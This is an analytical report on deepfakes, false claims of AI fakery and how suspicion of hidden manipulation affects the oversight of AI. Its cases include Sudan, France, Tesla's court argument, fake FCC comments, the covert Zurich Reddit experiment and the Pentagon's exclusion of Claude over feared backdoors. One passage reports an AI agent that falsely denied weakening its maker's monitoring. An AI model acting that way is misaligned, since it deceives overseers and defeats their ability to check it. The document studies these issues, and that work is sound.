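### Gabon's New Year address

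Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke in October 2018 and went abroad for treatment. According to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), the government said so little about his health that some people thought he was dead. The vice-president announced the stroke on 9 December, and on 31 December the government released a video of Bongo giving his usual New Year's address. On 7 January 2019, soldiers went on state radio and declared a "national restoration council". The coup failed within hours. The German broadcaster DW reported the presidency's announcement that the coup's leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, was under arrest and two of his soldiers were dead.

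Bongo looked odd in the video. Critics noticed that he blinked only about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the usual rate. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against him in two elections, called the video a deepfake and pointed out that Bongo's eyes moved out of time with his jaw. Experts couldn't settle the matter at first. Hany Farid told Mother Jones that something didn't look right, while Deeptrace Labs, a company that detects fake videos, thought it was probably not a deepfake. Later forensic analysis found no sign of alteration, according to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019). MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to some mixture of makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

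The soldiers' statement doesn't support MIT Technology Review's conclusion that the mere idea of deepfakes had been enough to speed up the unravelling of an already precarious situation. Obiang said the address had "reinforced doubts" about whether Bongo could carry out his duties, and City AM's *Soldiers seize radio station in oil-rich Gabon in coup attempt* (2019) reports that the plotters called it a "pitiful sight". These complaints about a sick president make sense only if the man on screen really was Bongo. The plotters had grounds for them. Oman Observer's *Gabon thwarts military coup during president’s absence* reports that he slurred his speech and seemed unable to move his right arm.

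The people who did suspect a fake also had reasons. The government had kept quiet about a stroke for weeks, and it had a motive to deceive because Bongo's family had held the presidency since 1967 and the constitution required an election within 60 days if he was unfit to rule. But not everyone who distrusted the government thought the video was fake. Marc Ona Essangui, a prominent activist, thought officials were hiding how ill Bongo was, but he believed the man in the video was Bongo and that a stroke explained the differences.

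In Gabon, a genuine video failed to reassure people, but the case is weak evidence that fear of deepfakes caused a coup. Soldiers overthrew Bongo in August 2023, four days after an election, which suggests that his hold on power was fragile regardless of what people had thought of the video.

### Real and alleged deepfakes in Sudan

Sudan offers better evidence because a researcher counted people's reactions. In April 2023 war broke out between the army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by the general known as Hemedti. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) found few deepfakes on Sudanese social media. Most false material was invented text or genuine footage taken out of context, but people often dismissed genuine recordings as AI-generated.

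| Recording | Origin | Sample | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Burhan planning an attack on civilians | AI-generated | 106 comments | 82.1% distrusted the post, 9.4% trusted it |
| Leaked conversation involving the politician Mubarak Ardol | Genuine | 105 comments | 91.4% distrusted his claim that it was AI, 1.9% believed it |
| Videos of Hemedti alive | Genuine | 378 people who had seen one | 52.6% believed it was real, 47.4% doubted it or were unsure |

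In the case in the first row, most commenters rejected a fake recording, but few did so because they could tell it was fake. Mohamed sorted the reasons they gave, and only about 10 percent mentioned AI. Some 37 percent attacked the Israeli news presenter who had posted the recording, and 16 percent accepted it as real but disputed his interpretation of it. The recording might have deceived many more people if someone they trusted had posted it.

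The second row shows a failed attempt to claim the liar's dividend. In July 2023 Ardol responded to the leak by saying that AI could now imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's. Commenters replied that no AI of the time could have produced several people talking over one another with a navigation system audible in the background. One wrote that Ardol was too unimportant for anyone to bother faking, which is the same argument from motive that Harris makes about propensity.

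False denials did better in the American experiments by Schiff and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Mohamed looked at the most-liked comments under Ardol's post, and people who comment on a politician's excuse are probably angrier than those who only read it. A denial that convinces almost none of the commenters could still soften the views of silent readers.

The third row shows the most damage. Early in the war, the army's supporters claimed that Hemedti was dead and that every sign of life was fake. Some said that AI had made the videos, others that they showed his twin or a humanoid robot, and well-known politicians repeated the story. In the survey, run by the Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, nearly half of those who had seen a later video of him did not accept it as real. This figure includes people who were only unsure, and some of the doubters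 must have suspected the twin rather than AI. Even so, it is a large share of people to be unsure whether the leader of one side in a war is alive.

Mohamed explains the difference mainly by what people wanted to believe. Ardol was asking the public to excuse a man many of them disliked. Many also hated Hemedti, so they had reason to welcome the rumour that he was dead. In the Beam Reports survey, a third of respondents said the news of his death had made them happy. The explanation is plausible, but three recordings are too few to establish it. Some uncertainty about any video is also reasonable in a war where both sides spread falsehoods.

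Suspicion of genuine videos evidently didn't stop Sudanese audiences from believing fakes. In March 2024 someone used AI to fake a recording of Hemedti conspiring with civilian politicians. It was publicly identified as a fake, but people later shared it as authentic, and national television promoted it.

### Two presidents blame AI

In October 2026, protests in France over school conditions and the cost of living turned into riots and looting. President Emmanuel Macron, speaking in Qatar on 21 October, complained of "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France". He was responding partly to Donald Trump, who had blamed without evidence Muslim migrants for the violence. ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026) notes that Macron didn't say which images he meant or how he knew they were false.

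He was right that such images existed. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) debunked one of the most widely shared. Loupia's *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées* (2026) describes popular accounts that mixed AI pictures with real photographs of the protests, including a girl with a misspelt placard and a Pink Panther in front of a riot-police truck. Elected officials and a police union shared some of these without checking them.

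The French riots were real, and much of the misleading footage of them was real video of other events. Lee and Summers, in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, examined three videos for the Australian news agency AAP. One, which supposedly showed migrants hanging flags on the Eiffel Tower, was AI-generated and got more than six million views on X. Looking for signs of AI would not have exposed the other two, which were genuine videos of thieves in a Los Angeles shop in 2023 and street vendors in Madrid five days before the riots.

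*Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), argues that a president who calls footage fake should name the clip, explain how it was checked, and correct the claim if it proves wrong. It concedes that Macron's remarks don't prove he was dismissing real footage. But a true but vague statement is dangerous because people can apply it to any footage. If a shopkeeper has a genuine video of looters, a viewer who dislikes what it shows can cite Macron to dismiss it, and the shopkeeper can't refute Macron because he never said that this video was fake.

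In September 2025, Donald Trump wrongly told reporters that a widely shared video of someone throwing a bag out of an upper window of the White House was probably AI. His own press office had already told *Time* magazine that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump added that if something really bad happened, he might have to just blame AI. Reporters could correct him at once because he was talking about one identifiable clip that his staff had already explained. Little was at stake, so the episode is better evidence of how readily the excuse comes to mind than of how well it works in a scandal.

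### Influence that its owners exaggerate

People who claim secret influence often have a reason to overstate it. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on Trump's 2016 campaign, advertised that it held up to 5,000 pieces of data on every American adult and could use them to predict voters' personalities and tailor messages to them. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that it had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, mostly without their knowledge, through a personality quiz app that also collected information about its users' friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. A former employee called the result a weapon of psychological warfare, and many people concluded that the company had decided both the American election and the Brexit referendum.

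The UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported to Parliament in October 2020 on her investigation of Cambridge Analytica. Her office confirmed the misuse of personal data, for which it had already fined Facebook £500,000, the most the law then allowed. But it found that Cambridge Analytica had mainly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. Some of the company's own staff doubted that its predictions were accurate and worried that its marketing exaggerated what it could do. The investigation found no significant involvement in Brexit beyond some early work connected with the UK Independence Party.

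Denham was enforcing data protection law and did not measure votes, so her findings don't prove that the advertisements had no effect. They do remove the main reason for thinking the effect was large, which was the company's own claims. The later British chatbot study by Hackenburg and colleagues also casts doubt on a large effect, because personal tailoring added very little to persuasion.

The Cambridge Analytica affair gave Facebook users good reason to stop trusting the company with their data. There was far less evidence that the consultancy had secretly steered a nation's vote. Both claims appeared in the same news stories, and a poll showing that people trusted Facebook less couldn't have shown how much of that loss was deserved.

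Some propagandists deliberately exaggerate how widespread an influence operation is, so that people lose confidence in elections or in what they read. Facebook, now Meta, calls this perception hacking. It can succeed without changing anyone's mind about a candidate. Facebook's 2021 report *The State of Influence Operations 2017–2020* gives an example. Just before the American midterm elections of November 2018, a website purporting to represent the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation known for its fake accounts in 2016, displayed a countdown to the election and a claim to be running thousands of accounts that could sway the results. The evidence on the site was a list of about a hundred Instagram accounts, most of them recently created.

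A hundred new accounts could hardly have changed the result of a national election. The organisation needed journalists and officials to repeat the website's boast, and it could count on some interest because it had run a real campaign two years earlier. Nobody measured whether the stunt made Americans trust the 2018 results less, so the case shows that the organisation tried to reduce trust but not whether it succeeded.

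AI should make such boasts easier to believe. In 2018 a sceptic could ask who was writing the posts for thousands of accounts, but one person with a chatbot can now plausibly claim to run them all. When a company discovers a real but weak operation, staying silent hides something the public is entitled to know, but announcing it without saying how few people saw the material advertises the operation.

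### Deepfake arguments in court

Unlike a viewer, a court has to decide whether to accept a recording. In 2018 Walter Huang died when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California while its Autopilot system was on. His family sued, and their lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded statements, including a 2016 claim that two Tesla models could already drive themselves more safely than a person could. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk couldn't remember the details and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of many deepfakes.

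In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called this argument "deeply troubling". She reasoned that it would let anyone famous enough to attract fakes avoid answering for what they had really said in public. The lawyers had relied on the general existence of fakes, but she wanted a reason to doubt this recording in particular. In a tentative order, she said that Musk should answer questions for up to three hours. Tesla settled the case a year later.

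Similar arguments failed in criminal trials over the attack on the US Capitol. Lawyers for at least two defendants suggested that AI might have produced or altered video evidence, and both were convicted. But in September 2025 another California judge, Victoria Kolakowski, threw out a housing lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake of a witness.

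Unlike social media users, judges can demand the original file, question the person who made it and punish a litigant who lies. These reported cases are still weak evidence that courts handle the problem well, because if a court believed a fake, or a lie about a genuine recording, the record would not show the mistake. A claim that a genuine recording is fake can do harm even when the court rejects it, because the side that offered the recording may have to pay an expert to defend it.

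The federal rules of evidence don't yet contain a provision written for AI. Under the existing rule on authenticity, the side offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and testimony from someone who recognises the voice can be enough. The committee that drafts the rules has worked on two changes:

- Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, such as an AI analysis of a crash. The committee published it for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed on 16 February 2026.
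- A draft Rule 901(c) deals with deepfakes. Someone who calls an item an AI fake would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee kept this draft in reserve instead of publishing it.

Under the usual timetable, no rule published in August 2025 could take effect before December 2027. Rule 707 would also not address an argument like Tesla's, because it concerns what a machine concludes, not whether a recording is genuine. The first step of draft Rule 901(c) does address that argument by turning Judge Pennypacker's objection into a procedure. A lawyer who could say only that deepfakes exist would fail at that step, and the other side would have to prove no more than it does today.

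### Counting fakes and false accusations

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is finding many more suspected AI fakes than it used to. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports that the charity suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 by October 2025. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (October 2026) reports that AI-generated false content had grown to nearly a quarter of everything the charity checked.

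That is far above the roughly 1 percent that Bengio and colleagues gave for content flagged as misleading on social media, but the two numbers measure different things. Full Fact chooses what to check, and it prefers claims that are spreading fast and might do harm. Its figure is also more recent, and image and video generators have improved. Neither number is the chance that a video in someone's feed is fake. A reader who took a quarter of fact checks to mean a quarter of videos would greatly overestimate the rate of fakes, like the suspicious viewer of the bribery video.

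Many of the fakes seem to be fairly harmless. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, assessed 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026, which people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times. It judged 94 to be substantively false or misleading, but rated only 46 of the 112 as having substantive potential to contribute to a specific harm, such as fraud, damage to someone's health or public disorder. The other 66 had little or none. The researchers describe the collection as a snapshot, so these shares don't apply to all AI fakes. They also rated potential harm, which is easier to find than actual harm.

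Counts of the opposite mistake, believing a genuine video is fake, are much rarer. Fact-checkers normally start with a false claim that is spreading, so they have nothing to check when someone privately makes this mistake. Even a public accusation of fakery may be archived with other false claims about videos rather than in its own category.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) comes closest to a count of suspicion in everyday life. Dibia used a language model to score how strongly the writers of 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers suspected that AI had written the book. About 38 reviews, or 4.4 percent, expressed suspicion. It was much more common for books about generative AI, where 13 of 37 critical reviews raised it. The rate across the other seven categories was about 3 percent, although it reached 5.7 percent for gardening books.

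Dibia could not establish how many of these suspicions were correct. Some reviewers gave solid reasons, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist, and several people independently made the same accusation about a few self-published titles. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow, formulaic writing. The suspicions were concentrated in books about AI, perhaps because the subject makes readers think of machine writing, or because more of those books are machine-written. Future studies could use books published before ChatGPT as a test, since any suspicion of those would clearly be mistaken.

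The percentages also overstate how suspicious readers are in general. The sample includes only one- to three-star reviews from among those Amazon's users found most helpful, so it leaves out everyone who liked the book. If only a few percent of the most visible complaints mention AI, most readers of ordinary books are probably not looking for it.

Without a proper count, a rough calculation can suggest which mistake is more common. Unprompted, people in the experiment by Groh and colleagues doubted about 5 to 9 percent of genuine items. Suppose someone sees 1,000 clips, 10 of them fake, and doubts 5 percent of the genuine ones. She wrongly doubts about 50 clips, so even if she spots every fake, her false suspicions outnumber her correct ones by five to one. If 250 of the clips are fake and she spots half of them, then at the same 5 percent rate she correctly doubts 125 clips and wrongly doubts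 about 38.

Where fakes are rare, as they were in Sudan, false suspicions therefore probably outnumber correct ones, even among people who are only slightly too wary. During the French riots, when AI images were spreading quickly, correct suspicions may have been more common. Most people who doubt a clip don't say so publicly, and the documented cases suggest that false accusations against important recordings are still few compared with the AI fakes that fact-checkers now find every month. But one false accusation can do more damage than dozens of fake pictures of a Pink Panther if it discredits the only evidence of a crime.

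## What suspicion could do to the oversight of AI

Evaluators, regulators, courts, journalists and the public oversee AI by checking AI systems and their makers. Like a witness with a phone video, someone who investigates an AI system needs people to believe the results. Fear of hidden manipulation could weaken oversight in four ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

| What suspicion could do | Closest real case | Strength of the evidence |
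|---|---|---|
| Make officials discount citizens' views as the work of machines | Fake comments on net neutrality, 2017 | Strong for the deception, weak for the doubt it left |
| Make people discount evaluators' findings | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, 2026 | Suggestive, but the case has other explanations |
| Send rules and money to an imagined threat | MKUltra | Strong for that case, thin for AI |
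| Help a company or official disown true records | Tesla's deepfake argument, 2023 | Good experiments on politicians, but the excuse failed in court |

### Fake comments to a regulator

In 2017 the FCC, the American communications regulator, asked for public comment on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, later found that about 18 million of them were fake (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021).

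About 8.5 million of the fakes came from a campaign for repeal, on which a broadband industry group spent $4.2 million, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. James told WBFO (2021) that marketing companies had lured people to websites with free gifts, taken their identities and invented comments in their names. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) adds that both sides had fake supporters, and that James found no evidence that the internet providers knew of the fraud. Another 7.7 million fakes, on the other side, apparently came from one 19-year-old student, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*

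This deception did harm whether or not anyone suspected it, because it misused people's names and obscured what the public thought. Suppose that, of the 4 million genuine comments, 3 million opposed repeal and 1 million supported it. Adding the fake comments from the industry campaign and the student would shrink that majority from 75 percent to 53 percent, with 10.7 million comments opposed and 9.5 million in favor.

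The doubt it left behind is a separate harm. An official who learns that four in five comments were fake has a reason to ignore the next large batch, including comments from real people. James counted fakes and did not study how officials treated later comments, so her figures can't show how often this happens. American agencies also have to respond to significant points rather than count comments as votes, and the soundness of a legal objection doesn't depend on who wrote it. Suspicion does more damage to comments that matter only if a real person wrote them, such as a nurse's account of what a hospital's AI system did to her patients.

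Chatbots make campaigns of fake public comments cheaper, and harder to spot because they can word every comment differently. An agency could still contact a random sample of the people named as authors and ask whether they had sent anything. But an official might accept that a commenter is real and still dismiss her opinion as something a chatbot put in her head. An identity check can't disprove that, and her own word may not be accepted either, just as nobody accepted the word of converts who were supposedly brainwashed.

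The petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this dismissal would usually be a mistake. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause, so an official who rejected them as induced by AI would mostly be discarding real opinions.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that they used dozens of accounts and had a human check the replies for harmful material before posting. The Decoder puts the total at 1,783 comments, or about 15 a day.

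The researchers deceived the models as well as the users. According to iAfrica, they falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. 404 Media reports that they also used AI to mine users' personal information.

Forum users can give an award to a comment that changes their mind. By that measure, the researchers' draft paper found the AI comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to Live Science. People who post there have asked for counterarguments, so they are probably easier to persuade than most voters. But the influence was covert and took place outside a paid survey, and it seems to have worked much better than the passing mentions of basic income in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. The replies in the Zurich experiment addressed the opinion that each user had come to discuss.

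The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They told the forum's members on 26 April 2025, complained to the university and published a list of the accounts. The university stood by its ethics approval but said that the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university then promised an investigation, and the researchers decided not to publish, as Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports. Reddit made formal legal demands. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who had come to the forum to escape nastiness on other social media, told The Washington Post (2025) that he felt violated.

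He had good reason to, because the researchers had used the forum's members as test subjects without asking them. That was a direct harm even if nobody became more suspicious of anyone else. According to the draft paper, users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, so the covert influence lasted four months, apparently without anyone suspecting it. After the announcement, members had sound reason to wonder whether the next articulate stranger was an AI.

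The moderators' statements are evidence of anger at the researchers and fear of further experiments, which are different from suspicion of other members. A researcher could measure that suspicion by counting how often members accused one another of being AI before and after 26 April, and how many of the accusations were correct. The list of accounts limited doubt about this experiment, because a member who remembered a persuasive reply could look up its author. But she couldn't learn from the list whether anyone else was running a similar experiment.

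### Evaluators who might have been fooled

People are sometimes reasonable to discount an evaluation of an AI system. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its AI agents had falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a system's own account of what it has done, and its maker may also have something to hide.

The discount should depend on how likely it is that someone rigged the test. In the earlier audit example, a clean result lowered suspicion from 30 percent to about 15. If a person thinks there is an even chance that a manipulative company would have rigged the audit to get a clean result, the same result lowers her suspicion only to about 23 percent.

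The best-documented dispute of this kind is between Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and the US Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade using it for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk, which excluded Claude from the department's systems.

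Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", with possible hidden biases or backdoors. He also thought Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation.

### Two courts and no secret sabotage

Hegseth relied on two laws, so two courts reviewed his decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled first, on 27 August. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Nobody disputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the department's systems, or see what users ask it. A deployed model doesn't change, and Anthropic can only offer a new one,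 which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it. The department had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and had identified no supply-chain risk from the company before 2 March.

Two incidents came closest to interference. In the first, in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even negligent. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael named no step Anthropic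 took to stop the use, and Anthropic's chief executive told the department that the company had no objection.

During the lawsuit, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere in mid-operation and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version of Claude. Lin replied that many defence suppliers could slip something into an update if they wanted to. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left "trust" as the only factor unique to Anthropic. Lin ruled that the law in question targets covert sabotage by an adversary, and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public.

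The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the other law on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a majority of two, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. This law is worded more broadly and covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean simply arranging or controlling something skilfully. On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. The judges wrote that they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

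Anthropic had pointed out that it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't go on using AI systems "trapped in amber". It also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break rather than spend time and money examining every contractor's use of Claude. It rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

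A military customer needs to know in advance whether its software will follow instructions. Thayer (2026) makes this argument for the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

Henderson read the same law as covering deceptive and deliberately subversive acts, but not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States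 Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree.

Neither court found secret interference, and the majority's reasoning didn't depend on any. A person could agree with that reasoning entirely and still believe that Claude contains nothing hidden, since Anthropic's restrictions were in a contract that the department had read. Michael's memo is better evidence that suspicion can override evaluation. The department had its own tests, but its records contain no discussion of them and no explanation of why they would miss a hidden bias.

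Even that evidence is ambiguous, because Lin thought the stated fears were a pretext. If she was right, the officials had a different grievance and didn't distrust the tests. Accusing the company of possible hidden tampering would have been a convenient way to act on that grievance, because the company had no quick way to disprove the accusation.

A penalty of this kind could also make oversight harder. Outsiders know about Anthropic's restrictions because the company stated them openly. If other companies conclude that such openness is dangerous, they may say less about what their models won't do. Lin found that the government's actions had already chilled speech.

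### Guarding against the wrong threat

Fear can lead governments to spend money on a danger that nobody has measured, as it did with MKUltra. There is little evidence that fear of AI does this. The alarmist article that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested slightly increased support for restricting online speech. That is some evidence of what voters might accept, but not of what governments spend.

If rules follow the popular fear, they will probably aim at psychological targeting. Yet in the large British study, tailoring hardly mattered, while the most persuasive chatbots often got their facts wrong. Random checks of chatbots' facts would address the inaccuracy that researchers have observed. Lawmakers sometimes cover both the feared problem and the observed one. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, for example, bans deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones.

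The Pentagon under Hegseth gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. The money this takes is well spent only if the threat was a supplier that refuses some lawful uses, since the department could remove that threat by switching to a supplier that allows them all. If the concern was hidden tampering, another company's opaque model would leave the department about as exposed as before, because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the other models.

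Spending on an exaggerated fear isn't always wasted, however. An auditor who checks a chatbot's answers for signs of secret political instructions will also come across invented statistics.

### Disowning the record

Much of the evidence against an AI company is text, such as internal emails, activity logs and screenshots of what a chatbot wrote. In the American experiments by Schiff and colleagues, false denials worked best against text evidence.

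Suppose a newspaper publishes a screenshot of a chatbot giving a teenager dangerous advice, and the company calls it a forgery. Anyone could have faked the screenshot in a minute. Reporters can put the same question to the chatbot, but it may answer differently each time, so failing to get the same reply proves little. The company's server logs would show whether the exchange took place, so the accused party controls the best evidence.

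This is an inference from experiments about politicians, who can rely on party loyalty. AI companies mostly can't, and courts can demand their logs. The judge in the Tesla case rejected the deepfake argument. In the Anthropic case, Judge Lin also admitted a damaging email as evidence of pretext. Michael had sent it to the company the day after the designation became final, writing "we are very close here" about a new contract. A false denial would therefore probably help a company most in the weeks after a story breaks, before any judge is involved.

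### The case for suspicion

A regulator who was certain that AI companies were honest would never pay for an audit. Suspicion also has a better record than the scares over popcorn and brainwashing might suggest. Government Technology reports that there were clear signs of fraud in the net neutrality comments in 2017, and James's investigators eventually counted the fraudulent comments. The members of r/changemyview suffered from too little suspicion, since they learned about the bots only when told. The Pentagon tests every new model, which is a form of routine distrust, and nobody in the litigation objected to it.

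Some companies and agencies have also earned distrust. The CIA drugged unwitting people, and the Zurich researchers posed as ordinary Reddit users. People who remember such cases have good reason to ask for proof. A campaign to make the public more trusting could remove the pressure that gets audits funded.

People who worry about excessive suspicion can accept all of this, because they object to what happens after the results come in. Suspicion is useful when it can be tested, meaning that some result would lower it. People who suspected that comments were fake could contact the supposed authors. The government's claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation could also be tested, by checking whether the company had access to deployed models. It did not, and the government stopped making the claim.

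The fear of a poisoned update is harder to test, but evaluators can give the old and new versions the same prompts and investigate any difference. They might still miss a change that appears only under rare conditions. The government's last argument, that it couldn't trust Anthropic after the company's hostility in the press, doesn't identify anything evaluators could look for in the model.

An auditor could find out which kind of suspicion critics hold by asking them beforehand what would reassure them. Some will name something specific, perhaps access to the training records or a second team that they choose, and the auditor can try to provide it. Others will answer that a clever enough system would pass any test. They might be right, but a regulator with money for only one more audit should use it to run a test that the first group asked for.

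## Which messages reduce the harm

A good message about fakes or hidden influence lowers belief in false items without lowering belief in true ones. Many experiments measure only belief in false items, so a message that makes people doubt everything can appear to work.

### Why both measures matter

Suppose a warning about AI fakes cuts belief in fakes from 40 percent to 30, and belief in true items from 70 percent to 60. A researcher who showed people only fakes would conclude that the warning works, but people would be no better at telling true items from fakes, because the gap in belief between the two is still 30 points.

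The harm from this extra scepticism depends on how much of what people normally see is fake. If 50 items in a feed of 1,000 are fake, the warning stops the average reader from believing 5 fakes and 95 true items. If 500 are fake, it stops them from believing 50 fakes and 50 true items.

Subtracting one percentage from the other is a crude measure of discernment, especially when few people believed the fakes to begin with. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar, separates people's ability to tell two kinds of item apart from their general readiness to call something true. The ability is:

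d′ = z(share believing true items) − z(share believing false items)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. In the example, d′ is 0.78 both before and after the warning, so both methods agree. But suppose a different warning cuts belief in fakes from 10 percent to 2, and in true items from 70 percent to 60. The gap narrows from 60 points to 58, while d′ rises from 1.81 to 2.31 because people have become better at telling the two apart. Yet in the feed with 50 fakes, the average reader believes 4 fewer fakes and 95 fewer true items. A single score may not show this, so it's worth looking at both columns.

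### Denying a rumour

The best-known experiment on denials, reported in *Using information processing theory to design marketing strategies* (Tybout, Calder and Sternthal, 1981), tested responses to a rumour that McDonald's used worm meat in its hamburgers. According to *Gilding the Lie* (Holton and Edmondson, 2012), an accomplice posing as a volunteer mentioned the rumour to the participants. In one condition, the experimenter then denied it. In another, the experimenter talked about taking a visiting mother-in-law to a French restaurant, where they had enjoyed a sauce made from worms.

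People who heard the denial rated McDonald's no better than people who heard only the rumour. Those who heard about the French restaurant rated McDonald's about as highly as people who had never heard the rumour.

The experiment is weak evidence about what a denial does for people who think a rumour is true, because hardly anyone in it believed the rumour. Two days later, 47 participants rated how likely the rumour was to be true, and their average was equivalent to −2.53 on a scale from −3 (very unlikely) to 3 (very likely). A denial therefore had almost no belief to remove. The rumour hurt McDonald's because people now thought of worms when they thought of its hamburgers, and a denial mentions worms again.

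Election officials can't copy the restaurant story because they can't make secret vote-steering sound appealing. Changing the subject would look like an attempt to hide something. But they can avoid repeating the accusation more than necessary.

Holton and Edmondson also blame refutation for the persistence of a rumour that Procter & Gamble supported a satanic church. The company received about 200,000 calls and letters in the rumour's first fifteen years and was still updating its denials in 2011. But nobody knows how long the rumour would have lasted if the company had kept quiet.

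*Source characteristics in denying rumors of organizational closure* (Bordia, Difonzo and Schulz, 2000) found that a denial reduced belief in a rumour, and anxiety, more when people saw its source as honest. Neither the source's knowledge nor its status had an overall effect by itself, but denials reduced belief most when the source was high on both. Bordia, Difonzo and colleagues later ran three laboratory studies of a rumour about an e-mail virus, reported in *Rumors Denials as Persuasive Messages*, and found some support for denials with strong arguments and a calming tone. The wording and the source's credibility made a visible difference among people who felt the topic affected them personally.

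An AI company knows more than anyone else about its chatbot's instructions. These results suggest that its expertise won't make up for a reputation for dishonesty, and that a denial would persuade more doubters if it came from someone they consider honest.

Liars can use a calming tone too. The studies measured how well denials work against rumours, but a technique that makes every denial more convincing would also help a company that really was steering its users. To measure whether people can tell true rumours from false ones, researchers would need to include some true rumours and check that people still believed them after a denial.

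### Checking a claim that a video is fake

In one experiment by Schiff and colleagues, fact-checking could eliminate the support that a politician gained by falsely calling a true story fake, according to De Kleer (2024) in *Cry “Fake News” and Gain Support*. Support doesn't measure belief, though, because a voter can accept that a remark was genuine and forgive it anyway.

The bribery example shows how a check might restore belief. The minister's talk of deepfakes raised the viewer's estimate of the rate of fakes to 0.05 and cut her belief in the bribe from 96 percent to 71 percent. Suppose forensic examiners then pass the video with a test that passes 95 percent of genuine videos and 20 percent of fakes. A genuine video is 4.75 times as likely to pass as a fake, so her belief rises to about 92 percent. If she thinks the examiners would pass anything that embarrassed the minister, her belief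 stays at 71 percent.

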